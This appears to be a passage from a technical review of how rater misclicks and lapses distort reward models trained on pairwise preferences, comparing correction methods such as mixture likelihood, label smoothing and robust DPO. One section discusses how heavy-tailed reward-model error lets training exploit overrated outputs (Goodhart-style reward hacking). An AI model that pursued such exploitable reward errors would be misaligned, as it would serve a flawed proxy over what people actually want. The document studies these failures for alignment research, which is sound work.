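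If the curve can take any shape, any error rate on a single pair is compatible with any gap. Kallus shows that the problem can be solved, apart from the overall scale, when there are at least three possible answers and enough variety among them. A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, and only some curves are consistent with all such sums, which is also why the ladder works.

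Kallus tested the methods against DPO, which assumes the logistic curve. In a simulation with 1,000 preference pairs, repeated 1,000 times, all the methods did well when the logistic curve was correct. As the true curve moved away from the logistic curve, DPO got worse, while the methods that estimated the curve directly worsened much less. A small experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model, showed a similar pattern over four runs, but Kallus advises reading the result only qualitatively.

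Neither experiment included lapses or heavy tails. Kallus made the true curve by averaging two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right. This flattens the curve in the middle, so simulated raters choose almost at random when answers are close but hardly ever choose wrongly when the gap is large. The results are good evidence that the wrong link function can harm DPO, but much weaker evidence about misclicks.

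*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) takes a less open-ended approach. It simulates people who weigh five features of each option, and compares a learner that knows the noise is logistic with one that models it as a mixture of three normal distributions of unknown position, width and share. The second learner had to estimate the noise and the weights together from at most 100 questions. It learned more slowly than the first when people had to choose one option or the other, but about as fast when they could also say that they were indifferent or torn.

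Flanigan and Si point out that a mixture of normal distributions has normal tails, so in the far tail it makes errors even rarer than the logistic does. Over a limited range of gaps, the mixture can still imitate a lapse rate. The largest possible gap in their simulation was 10 noise units, and a component could have a standard deviation of up to 50 units. With a component that wide, people choose wrongly 42% of the time even at the largest gap. That is close to a coin toss, so the component's share of the mixture would act much like a lapse rate. Their simulated people never lapsed, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of the extra flexibility when it isn't needed. Measuring its benefit would require simulated people who sometimes get obvious questions wrong.

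## What do unmodelled lapses do to inferred rewards?

When an analyst fits the Bradley–Terry model to a small set of choices, a single misclick on an obvious question can outweigh everything else the person chose. In a large set, individual misclicks average out, but the lapses make the inferred values too close together.

### A single misclick

Suppose a program is learning from one person's choices whether they care more about accuracy or a confident tone, and it starts by treating the two as equally likely. The first comparison is between a correct but hesitant answer and a confident one that is badly wrong. The correct answer is better by 10 noise units if the person cares more about accuracy, and the confident one is better by 10 if they care more about tone. The person cares more about accuracy but misclicks and chooses the confident answer.

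Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the observed choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who cares about tone picks the confident answer 99.995% of the time, and someone who cares about accuracy picks it 0.0045% of the time. The ratio is exp(10), so this one choice moves even odds to about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. With a lapse rate of 5%, the probabilities are 97.5% and 2.5%, and the odds move only to 39 to 1. A larger reward gap would barely change these odds, because the lapse-rate model gives even the most obvious question a 2.5% chance of error.

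The program then asks about pairs where the gap is only 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each choice of the more accurate answer multiplies the odds in favour of accuracy by exp(1), or 2.7, so ten such choices are needed to get back to even odds. Under the lapse-rate model, each choice multiplies the odds by slightly less, 2.6, but four are enough. A person who lapses on 5% of choices picks the less accurate answer in about 28% of these close pairs, and each of those choices cancels a choice of the more accurate one. Undoing the misclick therefore takes about 23 comparisons on average under the Bradley–Terry model and 9 under the lapse-rate model.

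One correct choice on another equally obvious pair would cancel the misclick under either model. The danger is therefore greatest when obvious questions are scarce, as they might be for an assistant that learns one user's tastes from a handful of choices. The danger grows if the program also chooses the questions, because at odds of 22,000 to 1 it may stop asking about that preference.

### Why large gaps shrink

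With more data, the problem changes. At a lapse rate of 10%, people choose the better option at most 95% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that is free to fit each pair will match that 95% with a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and can't infer a larger one. These are the gaps it infers from a very large number of choices:

| True gap | Inferred gap, 2% lapse rate | Inferred gap, 10% lapse rate |
|---|---|---|
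| 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 4.08 | 2.82 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 2.94 |
| 20 | 4.60 | 2.94 |

At the higher lapse rate, small gaps shrink by about a tenth, while a gap of 10 shrinks by 70%. Suppose a clumsy explanation is 3 units worse than a good one and a dangerous dosing error is 10 units worse. The dosing error is more than three times as bad as the clumsy explanation, but in the fitted values it is only 29% worse.

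The ceiling of 2.94 assumes many judgements per model parameter. Preference data sets often contain one label per pair, and a large neural network may be able to fit every label, including misclicks, in which case nothing limits the gaps between its scores. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for reward models trained on graded ratings. Once a model orders every training example correctly, multiplying all its scores by a larger number always reduces the loss. They also trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on human comparisons and tested it on new pairs. When it scored the wrong answer higher, the gap averaged 3.8 units and sometimes reached 20. A network that has memorized its labels can therefore produce very large gaps, some of them in the wrong direction. The compression result applies only when there are enough data to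 prevent this.

If an analyst can adjust only the noise scale, errors on obvious pairs make every choice look noisier, as with the ladder of eleven answers. Suppose half of the comparisons have a gap of 1, half have a gap of 10, and 10% of choices are random. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model shrinks both gaps to about a third of their size, 0.33 and 3.3. It predicts that raters get 42% of the close comparisons wrong, when they get 29% wrong.

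The inferred rewards also depend on which pairs the raters saw. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when the Bradley–Terry model is false, its fit converges to the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the example above, if one comparison in a hundred had a gap of 10 instead of half of them, the same raters with the same lapse rate would produce an inferred gap of 0.86 for the close pairs instead of 0.33.

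Comparisons with an obvious answer make an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit worse, as very easy stimuli did in Wichmann and Hill's simulations. But an analyst needs such comparisons to estimate a lapse rate.

The Bradley–Terry model can fit every pair at once only if the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, and lapses break this rule. If three answers are each 3 units better than the next and the lapse rate is 10%, raters favour the better of two neighbours by 9.8 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 96 to 1 between the first answer and the last, but the raters' actual odds are 18 to 1, so no set of scores can fit all three pairs.

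### When the order survives

If lapses are unrelated to the options and don't occur on every choice, people still choose the better of two options more than half the time. Compression therefore doesn't change which option looks better, and a flexible model with enough data will order each pair correctly. Lapses do increase the amount of data needed. For close pairs, a lapse rate of 10% requires about 23% more comparisons to establish which option is better, and a rate of 50% requires four times as many.

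This guarantee covers pairs that raters compare directly, but it can fail for answers linked only through others. Suppose answer A is 10 units better than C, B is 3 units better than D, and D is 3 units better than C, and raters compare only these three pairs. A is the best of the four, 4 units ahead of B. With a lapse rate of 10%, a Bradley–Terry model puts A 2.9 units above C. It estimates each of the two smaller gaps at 2.3 units, so it puts B 4.6 units above C and wrongly ranks B above A. This happens because lapses compress the one large gap more than the two small ones. If raters also compared A with B directly, as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit would put A ahead again, by 2.1 units.

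Afsharrad and colleagues tested how well a reward model keeps the order right when many of its labels are random. They started from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and trained it on HelpSteer2, a set of comparisons in which people graded how much better one answer was on a seven-level scale. They replaced a share of the labels with random grades and measured how often the trained model gave the better answer a higher score on two standard tests, RewardBench and RM-Bench:

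| Labels replaced at random | Correct on RewardBench | Correct on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

A random grade favours the wrong answer three times in seven, so with 75% random labels, about 32% of all labels favoured the wrong answer. The model still ordered 72% of the RewardBench pairs correctly. With 25% random labels, performance matched the clean baseline only on RM-Bench, although Afsharrad and colleagues write that it matched generally. On RewardBench it fell by four points, which could be partly chance. When the researchers moved labels by a single grade instead of randomizing them, the score was 80.8% with three-quarters of the labels moved and 84.6% with all of them moved.

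These results support the view that order is robust to random labels, with two limits. Both tests check only which answer scores higher, so a model could do well on them even if it had lost most of the difference between a gap of 3 and a gap of 10. Afsharrad and colleagues also ran the noise experiment only on their own method, which learns from the grades. A Bradley–Terry model that learns only from which answer won might lose more or less accuracy.

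### When the weights keep their proportions

Many reward models in research are simpler and score an answer by a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy, length and politeness. Such a model can't fit each pair separately, so the argument about order doesn't apply to it. Its weights need to stay in the right proportions, because these determine how much of one feature makes up for a lack of another.

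Brillinger showed in 1982 that, if the features follow a normal distribution, ordinary least squares recovers the weights up to a common factor even when the assumed link function is completely wrong (summarized in *Lifting high-dimensional nonlinear models with Gaussian regressors*, Thrampoulidis and Rawat, 2017). *Merging Two Cultures* (2021) derives this from Stein's lemma, a property of normal variables. For choice data, the lemma implies that the covariance between the choices and any feature equals the covariance between the value gap and that feature, multiplied by the average slope of the link function. Random lapses at rate ε multiply that slope by 1 − ε. Because the slope is the same for every feature, lapses shrink every weight by the same proportion.

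The method fails if the common factor is zero. Thrampoulidis and Rawat give the example of link functions that treat positive and negative gaps alike. Lapses make the factor zero only if people choose at random every time.

Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended the result to maximum likelihood and similar methods, which include fitting a Bradley–Terry model. They require three things:

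- The loss must be convex in the predicted gap, as the Bradley–Terry loss is.
- The expected loss must have a proper minimum.
- Among comparisons with the same true gap, the average of any other weighted sum of the features must be a linear function of that gap. Normally distributed features meet this condition.

Any set of weights predicts a gap for each comparison, and we can replace each prediction with the average prediction for all comparisons that have the same true gap. If choices depend on the features only through the true gap, this averaging can't raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. By the third condition, the averaged prediction is a linear function of the true gap, so some multiple of the true weights does at least as well as any other set. The argument still holds with random lapses, because a choice made at random doesn't depend on any feature.

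*Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) gives an explicit formula for the common factor in two-option choices with normal features, which Li and Duan did not. The factor depends on the spread of the gaps. With a lapse rate of 10%, a Bradley–Terry fit shrinks all the weights by about 13% if the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, and by about 29% if it is 3.

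Answers written in ordinary language can easily violate the third condition, because some of their most important features are either present or absent. Suppose half the comparisons differ only in whether an answer contains a dangerous error, which lowers the reward by 10 units, and the other half differ only in style, which is worth 1 unit. With a lapse rate of 10%, the inferred weights are 2.94 for the error and 0.89 for style. Their ratio is 3.3 to 1 instead of the true 10 to 1, even though every lapse was random.

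### When errors depend on a feature

Errors that depend on a feature can do more damage. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that reversing even a minority of labels can change the direction of the inferred weights if the reversals correlate with the features in a particular way. For example, suppose raters want accurate answers, and the more accurate answer is also the more confident one in 80% of pairs. If they choose wrongly on exactly the remaining 20%, every label favours the more confident answer. A reward model trained on these labels will learn to reward confidence, and collecting more of them will make its estimate more precise without correcting it.

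Real errors are rarely that orderly. The best measurements of their effects come from economics, where researchers can sometimes check survey answers against official records. In *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, Meyer and Mittag matched two US surveys to records of who had received food stamps in Illinois and Maryland. Among recipient households, 26% in one survey and 39% in the other did not report receiving them. Only 2–3% of non-recipient households reported receiving them.

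Meyer and Mittag first added random errors to the official records at these rates. In a probit model of who receives food stamps, the estimated effects of income and of having a household head aged 50 or over both shrank by 21–22% at the first survey's error rates, and by 32% at the second's. The ratio between the two effects stayed almost the same, as the theory for random errors suggests it might.

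With the households' actual answers, however, the estimated income effect was 18% too large in one survey and 12% too large in the other, while the age effect was 3% too large in one and 7% too small in the other. Misreporting was related to the households' characteristics, which happened to offset most of the shrinkage. An analyst who assumed random errors and scaled the effects up to compensate would have overstated them by about 39% and 73%.

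The errors distorted the sizes of the estimated effects much more than their signs. No signs changed in the food-stamp data, and in simulations with 30% of answers wrong, an effect's sign reversed only when the errors were strongly related to that variable. This suggests that analysts of preference data can usually trust an estimate of whether raters like a feature, but should be more careful about how much they like it. Meyer and Mittag's formulas also imply more bias when errors are concentrated at extreme values of a variable, which in preference data would mean errors on the most lopsided pairs.

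### From compressed gaps to trained behaviour

Whether compression matters depends on how the reward is used. A program that picks the highest-scoring of several answers uses only the order of the scores, so compression doesn't change its choice. Training a language model also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, so compression can affect it.

The usual method trains a model to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to a constant times the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. The optimal model multiplies the original odds between any two answers by exp(reward gap / constant). Suppose the constant is 1 and the original model gives a correct answer and a dangerous one equally often. The trained model would give the dangerous answer about once in 22,000 times with the true gap of 10, and once in 20 with the inferred gap of 2.94.

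A developer could restore the effect of the large gap by reducing the constant to about 0.29. But a style difference really worth 1 unit would then count as 3, and the trained model would favour good style much more than raters want. No single constant corrects both gaps. DPO's loss assumes the same relation between rewards and odds, so the compression passes directly to the language model.

Compression also changes how a system trades one goal against another. With the inferred weights from the earlier example, 2.94 for a dangerous error and 0.89 for style, four improvements in style outweigh a dangerous error, whereas it would take more than ten with the true weights.

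Decisions under uncertainty get worse in a similar way. Suppose a system can give a cautious answer, which is 1 unit worse than the ideal, or a bolder one, which is ideal if it is right and 10 units worse if it is wrong. The bolder answer is the better bet only if the chance of error is below 10%, but a system that maximizes the inferred reward would take the risk whenever the chance was below 30%.

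Compression may also slow training, because it reduces the variance of the rewards. Pukdee and colleagues cite recent findings that language models learn more effectively from rewards with higher variance.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward itself

Heavy-tailed errors by raters concern how often people pick a much worse option. They are different from heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward, where the reward model greatly overrates some outputs. Those errors become dangerous when training searches for the overrated outputs.

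In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as the true value plus an error, and ask whether a penalty on KL divergence from the original model keeps training safe. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed among the original model's outputs, some trained model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original. If the heavy tail comes from the error, the trained model's outputs may be no better than the original's.

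Suppose the reward of the original model's outputs exceeds t with probability 1/t². Outputs with a reward above 1,000 are then one in a million. Raising their share to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average reward and about 0.08 to the KL divergence. Outputs with a reward above a million are far rarer, but raising their share to one in 100,000 gives the same gain and adds only 0.00015 to the KL divergence. If the probability instead fell exponentially, as exp(−t), each of these changes would add about 10 to the KL divergence.

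If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty keeps increasing the true value, provided that the true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of true value. They also studied selection, where a system keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of unselected outputs, because the error accounts for nearly all of the extreme rewards. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

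The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. One model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model were approximately normally distributed. A search for text that this reward model would overrate found only extremely improbable text with modest rewards. Producing the best of that text 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about the two models, which were fairly small, but are weak evidence about later ones.

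Other penalties may protect against some heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses Rényi divergence, which limits how much weight training can put on very rare outputs. For a fixed amount of divergence, the average reward cannot grow without limit if the tail is no heavier than a stretched exponential. The 1/t² tail in the example above is heavier, so this result does not cover it.

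Random lapses by raters limit the reward gaps that ample data can support. If anything, this lowers the highest inferred rewards, so lapses alone do not create this kind of error. Modelling the lapses removes the limit and brings back some of the risk. With a lapse rate of 10%, choosing the better answer 94.4% of the time implies a gap of 5, while choosing it 95% of the time implies an infinite gap. Even with 1,000 comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the observed percentage is 0.7 points, so chance alone could turn the first figure into the second. An analyst who models lapses therefore also needs a prior or some other limit on the size of the inferred gaps.

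## How can a preference learner correct for a known error rate?

An analyst who knows how often raters choose wrongly by accident can keep those errors from distorting the fitted values. The analyst can build the error rate into the model's predictions, soften the labels, or change the loss (the quantity that training minimizes). These methods can give quite different values from the same data.

### What happened to the 10% assumption

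In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built the error rate into their model's predictions, an early use of a lapse model in deep reward learning. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. For a pair of clips with value gap d, the model therefore predicted that a rater would choose the better clip with probability 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + exp(−d)). This kept the predicted probability of either answer above 5%, however large the gap.

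They reported that this allowance for errors and several other modifications had helped in early experiments. They then tested six variations of their system, such as asking about random pairs or training one reward model instead of several, but none isolated the effect of the 10% allowance. The simulated raters in those tests also always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so there were no errors for the allowance to correct.

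Christiano and colleagues' results with real people suggest errors did some harm. On most of the Atari games, human feedback worked about as well as perfect simulated feedback or slightly worse, and it often did about as well as simulated feedback that used 40% fewer labels. They thought labelling errors might be one reason, along with inconsistency between contractors and the uneven rate at which labels came in.

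Later work mostly kept the Bradley–Terry model but dropped the 10% allowance for error. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the plain model as common in work on language models. It attributes all of the randomness to raters' biased judgements of the answers, so it does not account for misclicks.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, which documents a program for training language models with DPO, lists plain Bradley–Terry as the default loss. One alternative corrects for flipped labels, but the user has to supply the flip rate. Label smoothing is also available, with a default rate of zero, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. The list of losses does not include the mixture likelihood, which is closest to what Christiano and colleagues did.

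### Three corrections for the same flip rate

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and slips then reverse 10% of the labels at random. In 100 comparisons, the 90 preferences for A produce 81 labels for A, and the 10 preferences for B produce one more, for a total of 82. A flip rate of 10% is equivalent to a lapse rate of 20%, which is higher than most measured rates but keeps the arithmetic simple.

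Plain Bradley–Terry fitting minimizes the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. With enough data, it reproduces the recorded share of 0.82, which corresponds to a value gap of 1.5 instead of the true 2.2.

The mixture likelihood replaces P, the probability of the recorded label without flips, with (1 − ρ)P + ρ(1 − P), its probability when labels are flipped at rate ρ. If ρ = 0.1 and 82% of the recorded labels favor one option, the fit sets 0.1 + 0.8P equal to 0.82, which gives P = 0.9. This is the lapse-rate model written with a flip rate.

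Label smoothing leaves the prediction alone and splits the label. The recorded winner gets 1 − ρ of each label and the loser gets ρ, so the loss is

−(1 − ρ) log P − ρ log(1 − P).

Mitchell proposed label smoothing for DPO in a 2023 note and called it conservative DPO. In the example, each label counts as 0.9 of a vote for the recorded winner and 0.1 for the loser. The 82 labels for A give A 73.8 votes and the 18 labels for B give A another 1.8, so A's fitted probability is 0.756. Slips had already lowered A's share from 90% to 82%, and smoothing applies the same 10% error rate a second time.

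Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the votes so that flips cancel out on average. Let each label count as a votes for the recorded winner and b votes for the loser. A true preference should count as one vote on average, and its opposite as none:

(1 − ρ)a + ρb = 1

(1 − ρ)b + ρa = 0

The solution is a = (1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) and b = −ρ/(1 − 2ρ). With a flip rate of ρ = 10%, the recorded winner gets 1.125 votes and the loser gets −0.125. The 82 labels for A and 18 for B then give A 82 × 1.125 − 18 × 0.125 = 90 votes and B 10. Chowdhury and colleagues call this method robust DPO. Its loss is unbiased, meaning its average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true labels.

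| Method | What it changes | Fitted probability of A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | Nothing | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| Label smoothing | The label | 0.756 | 1.1 |
| Mixture likelihood | The prediction | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Unbiased loss | The loss | 0.90 | 2.2 |

Smoothing and the mixture likelihood use the same inputs, but Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is never lower than the mixture loss. The two losses differ greatly when gaps are large. For a label that agrees with a fitted gap of 10, the mixture loss is about 0.11 and the smoothed loss is 1.0, so smoothing penalizes a large gap even when the label supports it.

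Chowdhury and colleagues also object that the mixture likelihood, averaged over the flips, differs from the loss on the true labels. They are right, but the mixture likelihood still recovers the raters' true preferences if the model can represent them and the flip rate is correct, as in the example. If the model can't represent them, the unbiased loss has an advantage because, with enough data, it converges to the same imperfect fit that clean labels would have produced, while the mixture likelihood may converge to a different one.

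### How each method treats a surprising label

The methods differ more when a label contradicts the fitted values. The next table shows how strongly one label pulls the fitted gap towards the recorded winner at a flip rate of 10%. A gap of −10 means the model strongly favours the answer the rater did not choose.

| Fitted gap in favour of the recorded winner | Plain | Smoothing | Unbiased loss | Mixture likelihood |
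|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.0004 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −0.10 | 0.13 | 0.00004 |

Smoothing subtracts ρ from the plain pull, so the pull turns negative once the fitted gap exceeds ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.2 here. This is useful when each pair has only one label and the network is large enough to fit every label. Plain training then keeps widening the gaps, while smoothing holds each at about 2.2. With smoothing, a memorized misclick leaves a gap of 2.2 in the wrong direction, whereas plain training might leave one of 20. Smoothing therefore limits overconfidence, but it doesn't undo the misclick, and it shrinks large gaps that are real just as much.

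The unbiased loss adds ρ/(1 − 2ρ) to the plain pull, so a misclick does more damage than it would with no correction. Correct labels also pull harder, and because they are the majority, the average comes out right. A small data set may have too few labels for this to work. In the earlier example of a single misclick about accuracy and tone, the Bradley–Terry model moved even odds to 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. With a flip rate of 10%, a program that treated the unbiased loss as a log-likelihood would move even odds to about 270,000 to 1, while the mixture likelihood would move them to 9 to 1.

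Under the mixture likelihood, a label that contradicts an estimated score gap of 10 has almost no effect on the fit. It is therefore safer to start the optimization from ordinary Bradley–Terry estimates, as with other redescending estimators.

### The price of the unbiased loss

On a single comparison, the unbiased loss falls without limit as the fitted gap grows. At a flip rate of 10%, it is −1.25 at a gap of 10 and −12.5 at a gap of 100. The ordinary loss is already close to zero at a gap of 10 and can't go below zero, so widening the gap to 100 hardly changes it. Under the unbiased loss, a network flexible enough to fit every pair separately can therefore keep reducing its loss by widening the gaps, including those on misclicked pairs, without learning anything more about what raters prefer.

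Repeated judgements of the same pair help less than one might expect. Suppose ten raters judge the pair from the example. If all ten choose A, the correction gives A 11.25 votes and B −1.25, and the loss has no minimum. If nine choose A, the correction gives A ten votes and B none, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. There is a 44% chance that at least nine raters choose A, although the true gap is only 2.2.

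The mixture likelihood also produces an infinite best-fitting gap in these cases. But its loss is nearly flat by a gap of 10, so a weak prior or ordinary regularization (a penalty on extreme parameter values) is enough to keep the estimate reasonable. Christiano and colleagues adjusted their regularization to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, which limits how much a reward model can memorize.

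Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO's error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, for simple models whose training pairs cover the features well. Their proof assumes limits on the model's parameters and outputs, which prevent the reward gap between two responses from growing without limit. If a fraction ρ of labels is flipped, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

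These multiples are about right for close pairs but much too low for measuring the size of a large gap. At a flip rate of 10%, measuring a gap of 5 to a given precision takes about 22 times as many comparisons as with clean labels, whether the analyst uses the mixture likelihood or the unbiased loss. Raters choose the worse answer in about 10.5% of these comparisons, and nearly all of those choices are slips that carry no information about the gap.

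### Tests with simulated raters

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for systems that learn from preferences. Its raters are simulated, so the experimenters know the true reward. A perfect rater always picks the clip with the higher reward. The "Mistake" rater does the same, but a random 10% of its labels are reversed. The "Stoc" rater follows the Boltzmann model and makes no other errors. Other raters skip pairs in which both clips are poor, declare ties, or give more weight to the end of a clip.

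Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE, then the state of the art, and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. Both algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc raters. The paper shows the losses in graphs and does not give a single number for them. Neither algorithm allowed for slips, so the results show how learners from 2021 performed on wrong labels without correction.

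They also tried label smoothing with PEBBLE on one walking task with the Mistake rater, and found only marginal gains over five runs. They took the 10% from Christiano and colleagues but applied it to the label, replacing a label y (1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other) with 0.9y + 0.05. The 2017 model makes this adjustment to the prediction, which corrects for random errors, whereas making it to the label compounds them. The smoothing also assumed a flip rate of 5% when the true rate was 10%. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original assumption.

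Many simulations, including Kallus's experiments and those of Flanigan and Si, use only raters like Stoc, whose errors are mostly close calls. An algorithm that works well with such a rater may still have no protection against a misclick on an obvious pair. Simulations with the Mistake rater test for that, but its error rate is unrealistic because it is 10% whether the clips are nearly equal or far apart. Real raters make both kinds of error. The benchmark can combine them, but Lee and colleagues introduced one flaw at a time to isolate its effect.

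Chowdhury and colleagues ran a later test in which GPT-2 large, an early language model, learned to write positive film reviews. A program that classifies sentiment supplied the true reward. They discarded pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, kept 10,000 for training, and reversed labels at random with a probability of 40%, so obvious pairs suffered as much as close ones. They trained some models directly with DPO and others by fitting a reward model and then using reinforcement learning. These are the mean rewards of the finished models:

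| Labels and correction | DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, no correction | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flipped labels, no correction | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Flipped labels, smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flipped labels, unbiased loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The unbiased loss did best both times, while smoothing helped the reward model and slightly hurt DPO. This is good evidence that the unbiased loss works when its assumptions hold, because the flips were random by design. But a 40% flip rate would mean raters ignored the answers 80% of the time, which is far above a plausible rate of slips. Training also passed through the 10,000 pairs fewer than twice, so the models had little chance to drive the unbounded loss down by memorizing individual labels. The comparison did not include the mixture likelihood.

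### When the assumed rate is wrong

All of these corrections need a flip rate, and estimates of it are often poor. With ample data, both the mixture likelihood and the unbiased loss give the following gaps when the true flip rate is 10%:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap when the true gap is 2.2 | Fitted gap when the true gap is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 5.0 |
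| 15% | 3.1 | infinite |
| 20% | infinite | infinite |

Assuming too low an error rate leaves some of the compression in place, while assuming too high a rate stretches the gaps. Large gaps are extremely sensitive to an overestimate. For the true gap of 5, assuming a rate of 10.6% instead of 10% makes the estimate infinite. Smoothing doesn't have this problem, because a higher assumed rate only shrinks the gaps further.

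Assuming too high an error rate also discards information. At an assumed flip rate of 20%, the model treats an 80 to 20 split among raters the same as a 99 to 1 split, because it counts the whole minority as slips in both cases. If a fifth of raters really prefer the other answer, the fitted values won't reflect their preference.

*ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that report noise of 20–40% in preference data, but it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. Someone could easily use those figures as a flip rate, which would treat close calls and differences in taste as misclicks.

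Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, which means trying several values and checking each on data the model has not seen. On a set of human-rated dialogues, they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the model trained with 10% most often ranked held-out pairs in the same order as the raters. The best-scoring rate is a weak guide to the true rate, because the held-out labels contain slips too and, with enough data, any assumed rate below 50% gives the same order for each pair. Error rates on pairs where the better option is obvious are more direct evidence.

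How precisely the error rate must be known depends on how the reward model will be used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, because its purpose is to identify good ones. If so, plain Bradley–Terry may be good enough. But reinforcement learning and DPO also depend on the sizes of the reward gaps. At a flip rate of 1%, plain fitting shrinks a gap of 10 to 4.6, and label smoothing shrinks it to 3.9. For these methods, the best choice is probably the mixture likelihood, with the error rate set at or slightly below the measured rate and some limit on the size of the gaps.

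Using a single error rate also wastes data when raters differ in reliability. *RE-PO* criticizes standard methods for assuming that all labels are equally reliable. Suppose half the labels come from raters who flip 1% of them and half from raters who flip 19%. If both groups see the same pairs, an analyst who uses the average rate of 10% will still recover the right values with enough data. But an analyst who knew which group each label came from could estimate a gap of 5 just as precisely with less than a quarter as many comparisons.

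## Can individual wrong labels be found?

The corrections in the previous section apply one error rate to every label. An analyst who knew which labels were wrong could do better by reversing them and then fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Several methods try to find wrong labels by looking for choices that contradict the values inferred from the rest of the data. They can find many slips on obvious comparisons, but a slip on a close comparison looks the same as an honest choice of the worse answer.

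### How much one label can reveal

Suppose an analyst knows the true gap in value, d, between two answers and has one label, which has a 50% chance of being a flip. The best guess is that a label favouring the worse answer is a flip and a label favouring the better one is not. This guess is wrong only when the rater actually chose the worse answer. Luo and colleagues prove that its error probability is 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), the Bradley–Terry error rate, which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 4.7% at a gap of 3. No method can do better with one label per comparison, because the calculation already assumes the values are known exactly.

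Real flips are much rarer than one label in two, so an honest explanation is usually more likely. At a flip rate of ρ, the odds that a label favouring the worse answer is a flip are exp(d) × ρ/(1 − ρ). With a flip rate of 5%, 1,000 comparisons at each gap would look like this:

| Value gap (d) | Labels favouring the worse answer | Flips among them | Chance that such a label is a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
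| 1 | 292 | 37 | 13% |
| 2 | 157 | 44 | 28% |
| 3 | 93 | 48 | 51% |
| 5 | 56 | 50 | 89% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 99.9% |

With a flip rate of 5%, a label that favours the worse answer is equally likely to be a flip or an honest choice when the gap between the answers is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. With a flip rate of 1%, the gap has to reach 4.6. Some flips can't be detected because they turn an honest choice of the worse answer into a label for the better one. At a gap of 1, 27% of flips do this.

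Fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model first makes detection harder. If the model fits each pair separately and has plenty of data, 2.94 is also the largest gap it can infer at a flip rate of 5%. With gaps compressed this way, the estimated probability that a misclick is a flip would never exceed 50%, even on the most obvious pair. A detection method therefore has to give suspicious labels less weight while it fits the values.

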